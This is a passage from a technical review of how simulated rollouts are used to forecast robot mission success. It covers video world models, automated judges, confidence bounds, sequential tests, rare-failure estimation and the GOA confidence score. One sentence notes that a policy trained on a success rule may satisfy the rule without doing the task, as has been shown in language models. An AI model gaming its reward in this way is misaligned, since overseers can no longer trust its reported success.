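Errors accumulate as each generated segment becomes the basis for the next. Ma and colleagues compared 40-second rollouts with real recordings, scoring them on pixel-by-pixel similarity (higher is better). The score for SVD, a widely available model, fell from 14.1 in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight. The score for Wan 2.1, another such model, fell from 14.5 to 13.4. Adding a memory that always keeps the first frame raised Wan's scores to 19.8 at the start and 17.4 at the end. Even with this memory, a separate measure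 of how far the generated video departs from real video almost tripled over the 40 seconds.

A smooth video may also misrepresent the world. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coherence between frames from consistency of the underlying world. A mug might pass behind a box and reappear with its handle on the other side, even though each frame follows naturally from the one before. Mei and colleagues report objects that appear, disappear or deform in impossible ways.

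A video used to assess a robot also has to follow the robot's actions. If it doesn't, good and bad policies produce much the same result. Ma and colleagues found that how engineers feed in the actions makes a large difference. When they drew the gripper's planned path as an image aligned with the video, the score for following the correct path rose to 0.35, from 0.16 with no action input. Some common measures of video quality fail to detect when a video doesn't match the actions. For example, a completely still video scores well on background stability.

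Some outcomes that matter to an operator never appear on camera. For example, a video model does not track the survey drone's battery charge unless engineers add a separate model for it.

### Deciding whether a rollout succeeded

The program can read a battery level directly from the simulated state, but it is harder to decide whether a robot has folded a shirt properly. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and find that a judgement tends to reveal less about the task when it takes fewer resources and is more readily available.

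Engineers usually judge a run in a physics simulator by a rule about the final state, such as "the cup is on the shelf". The rule takes almost no effort to apply because the simulator gives the exact position of every object. But a rule that checks only the final position will pass a run in which the robot spilled the cup's contents on the way. The risk of such errors is greater if engineers used the same rule as the reward in training, because the policy may have learned to satisfy the rule without doing the task. Researchers have demonstrated this with language models, though not yet with robot policies. Papers that publish robot success rates seldom report how often the rule misjudges a run.

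A video rollout has no exact state to check, so a person may have to watch it and judge both whether the robot succeeded and whether the video is believable enough for the success to count. Ma and colleagues had three people rate each rollout from 0 to 3. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the rollout ended like the real run, and 0 or 1 meant that it did not. Within each pair, the higher rating went to the more realistic video. This method works for testing a video model against past runs, but before a mission there is no real run to compare with.

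Watching thousands of videos is slow, so Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text, to imitate the ratings. On more than 5,000 videos, its rating matched the human one exactly for 87.8% and was within one point for 99.2%. A one-point error can still be serious, because the step from 1 to 2 is the difference between a wrong outcome and a right one. Without such training, these models can judge physics poorly. When the researchers asked one to rate how realistically robots and objects interacted, its ratings had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11) with the human scores.

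A judge's errors carry over into the forecast. If a share p of the rollouts really succeed, and the judge accepts a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures, the reported success rate is ap + b(1 − p). Suppose 98% succeed and the judge accepts 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The reported rate is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 93.5%, so the failure rate appears to be 6.5% when it is really 2%. Running more rollouts reduces the random error in the reported rate but does not remove this bias.

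### Choosing the range of conditions

Even with perfect physics, a forecast is wrong if the rollouts have the wrong mix of conditions. Suppose the drone keeps enough battery in 95% of calm rollouts and 10% of windy ones. With the same drone and simulator, the overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78% if 80% of the rollouts are calm, but 27% if only 20% are calm.

The proportions can come from a weather forecast, a survey of the site or the logs of earlier missions. A sensible rule is to fix whatever the operator will know when making the decision and to vary the rest. For example, the forecasts for the simulated drone with the hidden payload cover a range of weights, but an operator who has weighed the payload needs a forecast only for that weight.

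Ready-made test sets are usually better suited to finding weaknesses than to forecasting how a robot will perform on a particular mission, because their proportions were chosen for another purpose. Ma and colleagues balanced successes and failures in their benchmark so that a video model would have to tell them apart. Wan and colleagues describe VeoEval, a test that includes unfamiliar conditions and ones designed to provoke failures.

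Conditions may also occur together. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) simulated a ground robot delivering supplies across terrain with craters and dust. Craters damage the robot, and dust disturbs its sensors and movement. The dust usually lies near craters, so the robot is most likely to go off course where that is most dangerous. An analyst who placed craters and dust independently would underestimate the damage.

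The same experiment shows what happens when a world model has the right physics but the wrong conditions. The world model moved the robot by the same rules as the test environment, but it contained only the obstacles on the robot's map. Before setting off, the robot chose whichever of three destinations had the highest confidence score. When the map was accurate, this produced significantly more deliveries over 100 attempts than choosing at random. Conlon and colleagues then ran trials in which they moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the map. In these trials, a robot that could repeat the assessment on the way made significantly more deliveries than one that relied on its original forecast, although the two had done equally well with an accurate map.

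## How many rollouts are enough, and how rare failures are found

A drone that fails one mission in ten still has a 35% chance of completing ten simulated missions in a row. Ten successful rollouts are therefore weak evidence that a drone is reliable. The number of rollouts needed depends mainly on how low a failure rate the operator wants to establish.

### Rollouts without a failure

Let q be the drone's true failure rate in the simulator, which nobody knows. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − q)^n. At a confidence level of 95%, the upper bound on q is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

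(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 10 clean rollouts, the 95% upper bound on the drone's failure rate is 25.9%, and with 25 it is 11.3%. If the drone failed more often than the bound, a batch of the same size would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean rollouts, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. For n clean rollouts, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

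The 95% means that an analyst who calculates such bounds for many robots will set the bound too low in at most 5% of cases. It is not the probability that this particular drone fails less than 11.3% of the time, which would also depend on what the analyst knew about such drones beforehand.

### Rollouts with some failures

If k of the n rollouts fail, the same reasoning leads to the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the highest q at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is at least 5%. That chance is the sum, for j from 0 to k, of C(n, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j rollouts out of n. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bound is the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any spreadsheet can compute directly.

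| Rollouts | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

An operator who wants a range instead of an upper limit can use the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of its rollouts. The interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 rollouts, and from 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030.

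Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate. GS and colleagues reject it for safety decisions because it is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. If none of 25 rollouts fails, p is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which would mean that failure is impossible.

The simple formula is still useful for planning. At a success rate near 50%, it gives about ±30 percentage points for 10 rollouts and ±10 points for 100. *RoboLab* (2026), the paper on NVIDIA's simulation benchmark, therefore recommends at least 100 rollouts for conclusions about a single task. Its own evaluation ran 10 per task and relied on totals over all tasks. Halving the width takes four times as many rollouts, so ±5 points would need about 400. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, also arrives at about 100. It reports that one leading group runs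 50 trials per task on real robots and 200 in simulation, and that the group chose these numbers without deriving them.

When the operator only needs to accept or reject a policy, GS and colleagues accept it if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the client's limit. They count a run as a failure if it misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a policy cannot appear safe by ending every run early. For a limit of 5%, 59 rollouts without a failure are enough. But this test rejects many good policies. A policy that fails only 1% of the time has a 55% chance of passing. With 124 rollouts, the analyst can permit two failures at the same confidence level, and the same policy passes 87% of the time. Allowing for a few failures is therefore worth the extra rollouts, provided the analyst fixes both numbers in advance.

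### Bounds on battery use and other measured outcomes

A failure rate does not measure how much battery the drone had left. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) gives bounds that use the measured values. Each rollout has a cost, a number that is higher for worse rollouts, such as the share of the battery the drone uses. The bounds require no assumptions about the shape of the cost distribution, and the number of rollouts needed does not grow with the robot's complexity.

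In the formulas below, J(1) ≤ J(2) ≤ … ≤ J(n) are the costs of the n rollouts in ascending order, and δ is the permitted error rate, which is 0.05 for a confidence level of 95%.

**Value at risk.** The value at risk at level τ is the cost that a share τ of all runs do not exceed. Its upper bound is J(k), where k is the smallest number for which

Bin(k − 1; n, τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here Bin(k − 1; n, τ) is the chance of at most k − 1 successes in n trials that each succeed with probability τ. Each rollout has at most a τ chance of having a cost below the true value at risk. J(k) is too low only if at least k rollouts have costs below that value, and the choice of k keeps the chance of this at or below δ.

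With 100 rollouts, τ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, k is 96, so the bound is the fifth-highest cost. If the fifth-highest battery use is 58%, the analyst can report that at least 90% of missions end with 42% or more remaining. The method needs at least ln δ / ln τ rollouts, which rounds up to 29 here. With 29 rollouts, the bound is the highest cost observed. The earlier formula also requires 29 clean rollouts to bound the failure rate below 10%, because the two calculations are the same.

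**Mean.** This bound uses a margin ε = √(−ln δ / (2n)) and a cost J_ub that no run can exceed:

bound = ε · J_ub + (k/n − ε) · J(k) + (1/n) · [J(k + 1) + … + J(n)]

where k is the smallest number with k/n ≥ ε. In effect, the formula removes a share ε of the rollouts, starting with the best, and puts the worst possible cost in their place. With 100 rollouts and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.122. If the drone used exactly half its battery in all 100, the bound on its mean use would be 0.122 × 100% + 0.878 × 50% = 56.1%. GS and colleagues use a simpler bound for mean rewards, known as Hoeffding's. Applied to costs, it adds ε times the full range to the average and gives 62.2%.

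The limit J_ub is necessary because a cost too rare to appear in the rollouts could still be large enough to change the mean. Battery use has a natural limit of 100%, but other costs may need an artificial cap. The value at risk needs no limit because it does not depend on how bad the worst runs are.

**Conditional value at risk.** This is the average cost of the worst runs, those in the top 1 − τ of the distribution:

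bound = 1/(1 − τ) · {ε · J_ub + (k/n − ε − τ) · J(k) + (1/n) · [J(k + 1) + … + J(n)]}

where k is the smallest number with k/n ≥ ε + τ. Setting τ = 0 gives the bound on the mean. The formula is demanding, because the margin ε now comes out of a small tail. For the worst 10% of runs, the analyst needs at least 150 rollouts to get any answer better than J_ub. Even if 1,000 rollouts all used half the battery, the bound would be 69%.

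All these bounds, including the one on the failure rate, assume that the simulator exactly reproduces the random behaviour the robot will meet, including the uncertainty about starting conditions and physical parameters. They also assume that the rollouts are independent and come from the same distribution. Analysts can largely ensure this themselves, for instance by resetting the simulator and drawing fresh noise for every rollout, as GS and colleagues do. Cutting one long run into twenty pieces does not produce twenty independent samples. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator never reproduces the robot's conditions exactly, and they derive wider bounds for one that is wrong by a stated amount.

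They checked the bounds on three creatures in the MuJoCo physics simulator, Half Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer. For each bound, they ran a fixed plan 10,000 times to find the true value. They then calculated the bound 1,000 times, each time from 100 new rollouts. With δ = 0.2, each bound should hold at least 80% of the time, and all four did. The bounds on the failure rate and on the value at risk (with τ = 0.7) were close to the true values, while the other two were looser.

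In another experiment, Vincent and colleagues decided whether each of 20 plans for the Ant would keep its body at a safe height in at least 70% of runs. They based each decision on only 10 rollouts and wrongly accepted unsafe plans less than 20% of the time, as the theory guarantees. These experiments confirm the statistical method but not the simulator's accuracy, because the "true" values came from the same simulator as the rollouts. Only the starting state varied between runs.

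### Several policies or several questions

Suppose an engineer calculates a bound for each of 100 policies and picks the policy with the lowest bound. Vincent and colleagues point out that if all 100 policies are actually identical, the engineer has only picked the luckiest batch of rollouts, and its bound is probably too low.

If each bound holds with probability 1 − δ and every policy has its own rollouts, the lowest of m bounds is sure to hold only with probability (1 − δ)^m. For 20 policies and δ = 0.05, that is 36%. The remedy, known as the Šidák correction, is to calculate each bound with a smaller error rate:

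δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

For 20 policies, δ′ is about 0.0026. To show a failure rate below 10%, the chosen policy then needs 57 rollouts without a failure instead of 29.

Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot hand turning over an egg of uncertain density and friction. They ran each of 20 plans 30 times and chose the plan with the lowest bound on its value at risk, with τ = 0.7 and δ = 0.2. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound for the chosen plan failed to hold 80% of the time, while the corrected bound succeeded. With these settings, the correction uses the fourth-highest of a plan's 30 costs as the bound instead of the seventh-highest.

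When simulation takes little compute, an analyst can avoid the correction by choosing the policy on one batch of rollouts and calculating its bound from a fresh batch. Luck in the first batch then cannot bias the bound.

Using the same rollouts to answer several questions has a similar effect. If an operator receives separate 95% bounds for battery, arrival time and targets, the chance that all three hold may be as low as 85%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the error rate by the number of questions, giving 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017 for each. The Šidák correction does not apply, because the answers come from the same runs and are not independent. Showing that the failure rate is below 10% on each question then takes 39 rollouts without a failure instead of 29. Vincent and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction for engineers who test several policies on one shared set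 of simulated environments.

An operator might also try several thresholds on the same outcome, asking about 40% battery, then 35%, then 30%. With 95% confidence, the true share of runs that meet a threshold is at most ε below the observed share, for all thresholds at once. Vincent and colleagues use this result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, to derive their bound on the mean. The operator can therefore choose z* after seeing the results, but the bound on the failure rate is looser. With 25 clean rollouts, it is 24.5% instead of 11.3%.

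### Stopping when the result looks good

If a drone fails 10% of its missions, a batch of 29 simulated rollouts has a 4.7% chance of being clean, meaning it contains no failures. That is within the 5% allowed at the 95% confidence level. But if an analyst simulates batch after batch until one is clean and reports only that batch, the chance of getting a clean batch within the first ten is 38%. Extending a single batch and recalculating the bound after every few rollouts causes the same problem, because each recalculation is another chance for a lucky result.

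In an example in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), ordinary intervals with a nominal error rate of 10% reached an error rate of 70% when checked continuously over 500 observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated opinion surveys in which the effect under study did not exist. An ordinary 5% test, repeated after every 10 respondents up to 2,500, found an effect at some point in about 35% of the surveys. A test designed for repeated checks found one in fewer than 5%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, warns that the data alone may not reveal such a mistake. An assessment should therefore state its stopping rule, meaning how the experimenter decided when to stop.

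Sequential tests make it safe to look after every rollout. Many of them work like a bet against the claim that the robot is bad. Suppose the analyst wants to show that the failure rate is below 10%:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each successful rollout, multiply the score by 1.05. After each failure, multiply it by 0.55.
3. If the score reaches 20, stop and conclude that the failure rate is below 10%.

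If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If the rate is higher, the average is below 1, so in either case the score does not grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test continues.

With these multipliers, a positive result takes 62 clean rollouts, compared with 29 for a batch of fixed size. However, the test can continue after a failure, which cancels the gain from about 12 successes. A drone that fails 1% of the time would typically pass after about 70 rollouts. The analyst can change the multipliers during the test, as long as they choose each one before the rollout it applies to and the average multiplier at a 10% failure rate never exceeds 1.

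Recent sequential tests for robots mostly compare two policies. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) introduced one such test, N-SCORE, in *Beyond Binary Success*. It multiplies its score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each pair of runs, where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies on a scale from 0 to 1. The program sets ξ, the size of the bet, from earlier results. The researchers applied several sequential tests to 2,000 simulated rollouts covering five robot-arm tasks. The tests saved 25–35% of the rollouts when each run only passed or failed, and about 70% when runs also earned partial credit for completed steps. On one of the five tasks, no test could distinguish the two policies even after 200 rollouts of each.

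With an earlier test called STEP, the analyst sets a maximum number of trials and the test spreads the permitted error over them. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tried STEP and two other sequential tests on real robots in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. For two towel-folding policies with success rates of 56% and 92%, the tests reached a decision after 17 to 23 of the 50 available trials of each policy. None reached a decision in 100 trials when comparing two policies that put a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time.

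An operator who needs a range instead of a verdict can use a confidence sequence, the sequential counterpart of a confidence interval. It gives a new interval after every rollout, and the chance that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* advises researchers who stop early to report a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary interval.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

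Plain sampling needs many rollouts when failures are rare. Showing that fewer than 1 mission in 10,000 fails takes about 30,000 rollouts without a failure. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about a million. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulating 2,000 highway manoeuvres of a commercial self-driving truck took more than 26 hours. At that speed, 30,000 manoeuvres would take more than two weeks.

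More efficient methods have different goals. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the last gives the operator a failure rate, and importance sampling and splitting methods are designed to estimate it.

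Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality. To correct for this, it weights each rollout by the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed rollouts' weights divided by the total number of rollouts.

Suppose severe gusts occur on 1% of missions. The drone fails in 20% of the missions with gusts and in none of the others, so its true failure rate is 0.2%. In 1,000 ordinary rollouts the analyst would expect two failures, and there is a 14% chance of seeing none. With importance sampling, the analyst puts gusts into half of the rollouts:

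- A rollout with gusts has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02.
- A rollout without gusts has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98.
- About 100 of the 500 rollouts with gusts fail, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%.

The standard error is 0.019 percentage points, compared with 0.141 for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 55,000 rollouts to be as precise.

The method fails when the exaggerated conditions leave out some of the ways the drone can fail. Say the drone also fails in 1% of missions without gusts, which raises its true failure rate to 1.19%. If the analyst puts gusts into 99.9% of the rollouts, only about one rollout in 1,000 is gust-free. In 99 of 100 such studies, no gust-free rollout fails, and the estimate stays near 0.2%. In the remaining study, one does fail, and its weight of 990 pushes the estimate to about 99%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*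 (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and describes how it can make estimates for rare language model outputs collapse.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) limits the weights by drawing a fixed share of the rollouts from the real distribution. If a share α comes from the exaggerated distribution, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the largest possible weight is 2.

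Weighted failures no longer follow the binomial distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement:

failure rate ≤ Z + √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7W · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Z is the estimated failure rate, and V is the variance of the weighted results (the weight for a failed rollout, 0 for a successful one). When the exaggerated conditions match the failures well, V is small and the gap between the bound and the true rate shrinks roughly as 1/n, instead of 1/√n for plain sampling. This difference appeared in a simulation of a car braking behind another.

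However, the formula may not help when the sample is small. In the example with 500 gusty rollouts, it gives an upper bound of about 2.0%, although the estimate is precise. Two failures in 1,000 ordinary rollouts would give a Clopper-Pearson bound of about 0.6%. The new bound becomes tighter than the Clopper-Pearson bound only at around 100,000 rollouts. Part of the reason is that 99% of missions have no gusts, and 500 gust-free rollouts without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 0.6% in those conditions.

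Splitting methods break a rare failure into a series of more common steps. In the best-known version, subset simulation, the analyst might study how often the drone ends with less than 5% battery:

1. Simulate 1,000 missions and find the level that the worst tenth fall below, say 30%.
2. Make small random changes to the wind and other inputs of those 100 runs. Keep the changed runs that also end below 30%, with a rule that preserves the real proportions of the conditions, until there are 1,000.
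3. Find the level that the worst tenth of these fall below, say 18%, and repeat.
4. Multiply the shares. If the level reaches 5% at the fourth stage, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

This takes about 4,000 rollouts. The same number of ordinary rollouts would contain no such failure two times out of three. The method needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, so it is little help with a sudden software crash that has no near misses. Runs in the later stages are also variations on one another, so the simple binomial bounds do not apply.

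*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for self-driving vehicles, recommends subset simulation for estimating failure rates in realistic traffic. Practitioners who took part in the review said they already used similar techniques, but that these struggle when a scenario has many variables. Subset simulation also has difficulty with a drone that can fail in several unrelated ways, because the early stages may discard all the runs that lead to one of those failures. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for such cases.

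### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen. It trains a second program, by trial and error, to disturb the robot until it fails. Warner and colleagues used AST on the truck's planning software, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane. At each moment, the program added an error to the position at which the truck perceived the other vehicle. The program earned more reward for plausible errors than for implausible ones. If a run ended without a collision, the program received a penalty that grew with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

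They also tested diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which is meant to find a varied set of plausible failures. It trains a generative neural network on the disturbances that bring the vehicles closest together, samples new disturbances from the network, and repeats.

| Method | Simulated runs after training | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the disturbances | Computing cost per collision |
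|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (no training) | 2,000 | 0% | not applicable | not applicable |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The collision percentages measure how efficiently each method finds failures, not how often the truck fails. AST caused a collision in almost every run because Warner and colleagues trained it to, and its disturbances were far less probable than those from DiFS. Only the first row supports a claim about the truck's failure rate. By the formula for clean rollouts, 2,000 runs without a collision put that rate below 0.15% per manoeuvre at 95% confidence. This bound holds only for the assumed sensor errors, which Warner and colleagues set to the largest that a safety specification would allow instead of measuring the real ones.

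The examples are still useful to engineers. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the nine DiFS collisions to the planner. In the other four, braking could no longer have prevented the crash. AST tends to find variations of one failure, but the weakness it found was not limited to one scenario. When Warner's team changed the vehicle's cut-in distance by five metres in either direction, the same trained program caused a collision in all 100 runs at both distances.

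Counting failure examples can mislead even when nobody mistakes the count for a failure rate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 reported failure scenarios, of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 were variations that differed in objects irrelevant to how the vehicle should drive.

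## Condensing the outcome distribution into a confidence score

Generalized outcome assessment (GOA) measures how far each rollout ends above or below the threshold z*, whereas the share of successful rollouts counts only whether each one passed. GOA totals the margins above z* and the shortfalls below it, then converts the ratio of the two totals into a confidence score between −1 and 1. The score is not a probability, and two missions with the same chance of success can have very different scores.

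### Partial moments and their ratio

Take an outcome z for which higher values are better, and let f(z) be its probability density. Israelsen and colleagues start from two averages, known as partial moments:

UPM = ∫ (z − z*)^α f(z) dz, over all z above z*

LPM = ∫ (z* − z)^α f(z) dz, over all z below z*

With α = 1, the upper partial moment (UPM) is the average margin over the threshold, counting runs that fall short as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, counting runs that succeed as zero. With rollouts instead of a density, each integral becomes an average over all runs.

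One of Israelsen and colleagues' test cases has a threshold of 0 and two equally likely outcomes, −5 and 25. The UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so their ratio is 5. A raw ratio is awkward to report, because all the bad results lie between 0 and 1 while the good ones can run to infinity. A logistic function of its logarithm puts both on the same scale:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−k · ln(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPM^k − LPM^k) / (UPM^k + LPM^k)

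The number k sets how steep the curve is around the neutral point, where the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. GOA uses k = 1, so a ratio of 5 gives a score of 0.67 and a ratio of 1/5 gives −0.67. A ratio of 5 would give 0.38 with k = 0.5 and 0.92 with k = 2. Changing k never changes the sign of a score or the ranking of two missions, but it can move a score across the cut-off for a verbal label.

When α and k are both 1, the formula has a simpler form. The average margin minus the average shortfall is the mean outcome minus z*, and their sum is the average distance from z*. Therefore:

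score = (mean − z*) / (average distance from z*)

In the test case, this is 10/15. The sign of the score depends only on whether the mean outcome beats the threshold, and risk affects only the score's size, through the average distance. The score still depends heavily on the mean, which hid the delivery truck's two clusters of arrivals and captures.

### GOA's version for ranked classes

GOA works with ranked classes, where many runs can land exactly on the threshold. In the formula above, such a run has a margin of zero and adds nothing to the UPM, although it is a success. GOA therefore adds 1 to every margin at or above the threshold:

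DUPM = Σ (z − z* + 1) · P(z), over all classes z ≥ z*

DLPM = Σ (z* − z) · P(z), over all classes z < z*

GOA = (DUPM − DLPM) / (DUPM + DLPM)

P(z) is the share of rollouts in class z, and D stands for "discrete". A rollout in the threshold class has a weight of 1, and a rollout one class higher has a weight of 2. Below the threshold, the nearest class has a weight of 1, the next has a weight of 2, and so on.

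In an invented example of 25 rollouts, a drone reaches no targets once, one target twice, two targets 9 times, three targets 10 times and four targets 3 times. If the operator requires at least three targets, the successes contribute 10 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 16 and the failures contribute 9 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 16. The two totals are equal, so the score is 0.

| Targets required (z*) | Weighted successes | Weighted failures | Score | Share of successes |
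|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 4 | 0.81 | 88% |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 52% |
| 4 | 3 | 38 | −0.85 | 12% |

(The weighted totals are 25 times DUPM and DLPM. Dividing both by 25 does not change the score.)

Without the extra 1, the score for three targets would be (3 − 16)/(3 + 16) = −0.68, even though more than half of the runs succeed. The extra 1 also moves the neutral point, so GOA is positive when the mean plus the share of successes exceeds z*. In the example, the mean is 2.48 targets and the share of successes is 0.52, which add up to exactly 3.

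### Why count margins at all

Israelsen and colleagues take the idea from engineering, where a designer's confidence in a part grows with the safety margin and shrinks with uncertainty about the load. In their test case with outcomes of −5 and 25, the odds of success are even, but the possible gain is five times the possible loss. They think an evaluator should see this difference. In an earlier paper, from 2018, Israelsen and colleagues wrote that a score based on partial moments, unlike the mean, reflects the shape of the whole distribution. The variance does not distinguish unusually good runs from unusually bad ones.

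The exponent α controls how much the margins matter. Suppose 70% of runs miss the threshold by one class and 30% exceed it by four classes, so that the failures have a weight of 1 and the successes a weight of 5. Raising these weights to the power α gives:

- α = 0: (0.3 − 0.7) / (0.3 + 0.7) = −0.40. Every run counts the same, and the ratio is simply the odds of success.
- α = 1: (1.5 − 0.7) / (1.5 + 0.7) = 0.36.
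- α = 2: (7.5 − 0.7) / (7.5 + 0.7) = 0.83. The few large successes dominate.

Israelsen and colleagues choose α = 1 because people can understand an average gain and an average loss. They consider α = 0 too coarse for most purposes and higher values too abstract for anyone but system designers.

The score is also meant to match the way people judge risk. Cumulative prospect theory, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes three ways people depart from maximising an average. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. They weigh losses differently from gains, usually more heavily. They also overweight the probability of extreme outcomes and underweight that of ordinary ones. Modelling all this would require a value curve and a probability curve for each operator, and these are hard to measure.

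Partial moments avoid that problem by omitting most of prospect theory. GOA keeps the reference point, z*, but it gives a shortfall of two classes the same weight as a success with a weight of two, and it does not adjust the probabilities. With different exponents for gains and losses, partial moments can reproduce typical prospect-theory values, but Israelsen and colleagues use the same exponent for both so that the two sides of the ratio have the same units. GOA is therefore only loosely linked to human judgement. If an operator felt losses twice as strongly as gains, the score for three targets in the invented example would be (16 − 32)/(16 + 32) = −0.33 instead of 0.

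### The Omega ratio

The same ratio has a long history in finance. Keating and Shadwick (2002), in *A Universal Performance Measure*, introduced it as the Omega function for comparing investments:

Ω(r) = ∫ (1 − F(x)) dx above r, divided by ∫ F(x) dx below r

F(x) is the probability of a return of at most x, and r is the return below which the investor counts a loss. The integral in the numerator is the average gain over r, and the one in the denominator is the average shortfall below r, so Omega is UPM/LPM with α = 1.

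The term "Omega ratio" can be confusing because Israelsen and colleagues use it for the plain odds of success, with α = 0, while in finance it keeps its original meaning. *A Two-Stage Decision Support System for Sustainability-Aware Long Short Portfolio Optimization* (2026) defines it as expected excess divided by expected shortfall, and *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020) writes it as 1 + (mean − threshold) / expected shortfall. A reader who looks up the term to understand a robot's score should check which meaning the robot's designers used.

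Keating and Shadwick proved that Omega equals 1 when the threshold is the mean and that it falls as the threshold rises. The Omega values at all thresholds together contain the same information as the whole distribution, but a single value contains much less, and the choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. They compare two investments that both have a mean return of 7, with variances of 1.44 and 2.25. The steadier one is better for an investor who needs at least 6, but the more variable one is better for an investor who needs 8, because only an unusually good year will reach 8. Likewise, if an operator sets the threshold above the drones' average performance, the less predictable drone will score higher.

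Later work in finance was less enthusiastic. Benhamou, Guez and Paris (2019), in *Omega and Sharpe ratio*, call the measure "oversold". They show that for bell curves and a wider family of symmetric distributions, Omega picks the same best portfolio as the older Sharpe ratio, which divides the average excess return by the standard deviation. For a robot whose outcomes follow a bell curve, the continuous score depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from the threshold. The same is true of the chance of success, so the two always rank missions in the same order:

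| Mean above the threshold by | Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.56 | 69% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.86 | 84% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.99 | 98% |

The score can therefore add something only when outcomes are lopsided or fall into clusters, as the truck's do.

Benhamou and colleagues also review two more serious objections. Caporin and others found in 2018 that the mean return very strongly influences Omega. Bernard and others proved in 2019 that an investor who trades continuously to maximise Omega takes excessive risks. GOA grades a finished policy, so this second problem arises only when a person or program uses the scores to choose. The ground robot in the 2023 delivery experiment did this when it picked the destination with the highest score. Suppose one destination has the outcomes from the α example, with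 a 30% chance of success and a score of 0.36. At another, 60% of runs barely succeed and 40% narrowly fail, for a score of 0.20. The robot would choose the first destination, where it succeeds half as often.

### When the score and the success rate disagree

For a yes-or-no outcome, GOA and the success rate are equivalent. There are only two classes and every weight is 1, so a success rate of p gives a score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. For example, a score of 0.6 means that 80% of the rollouts succeeded.

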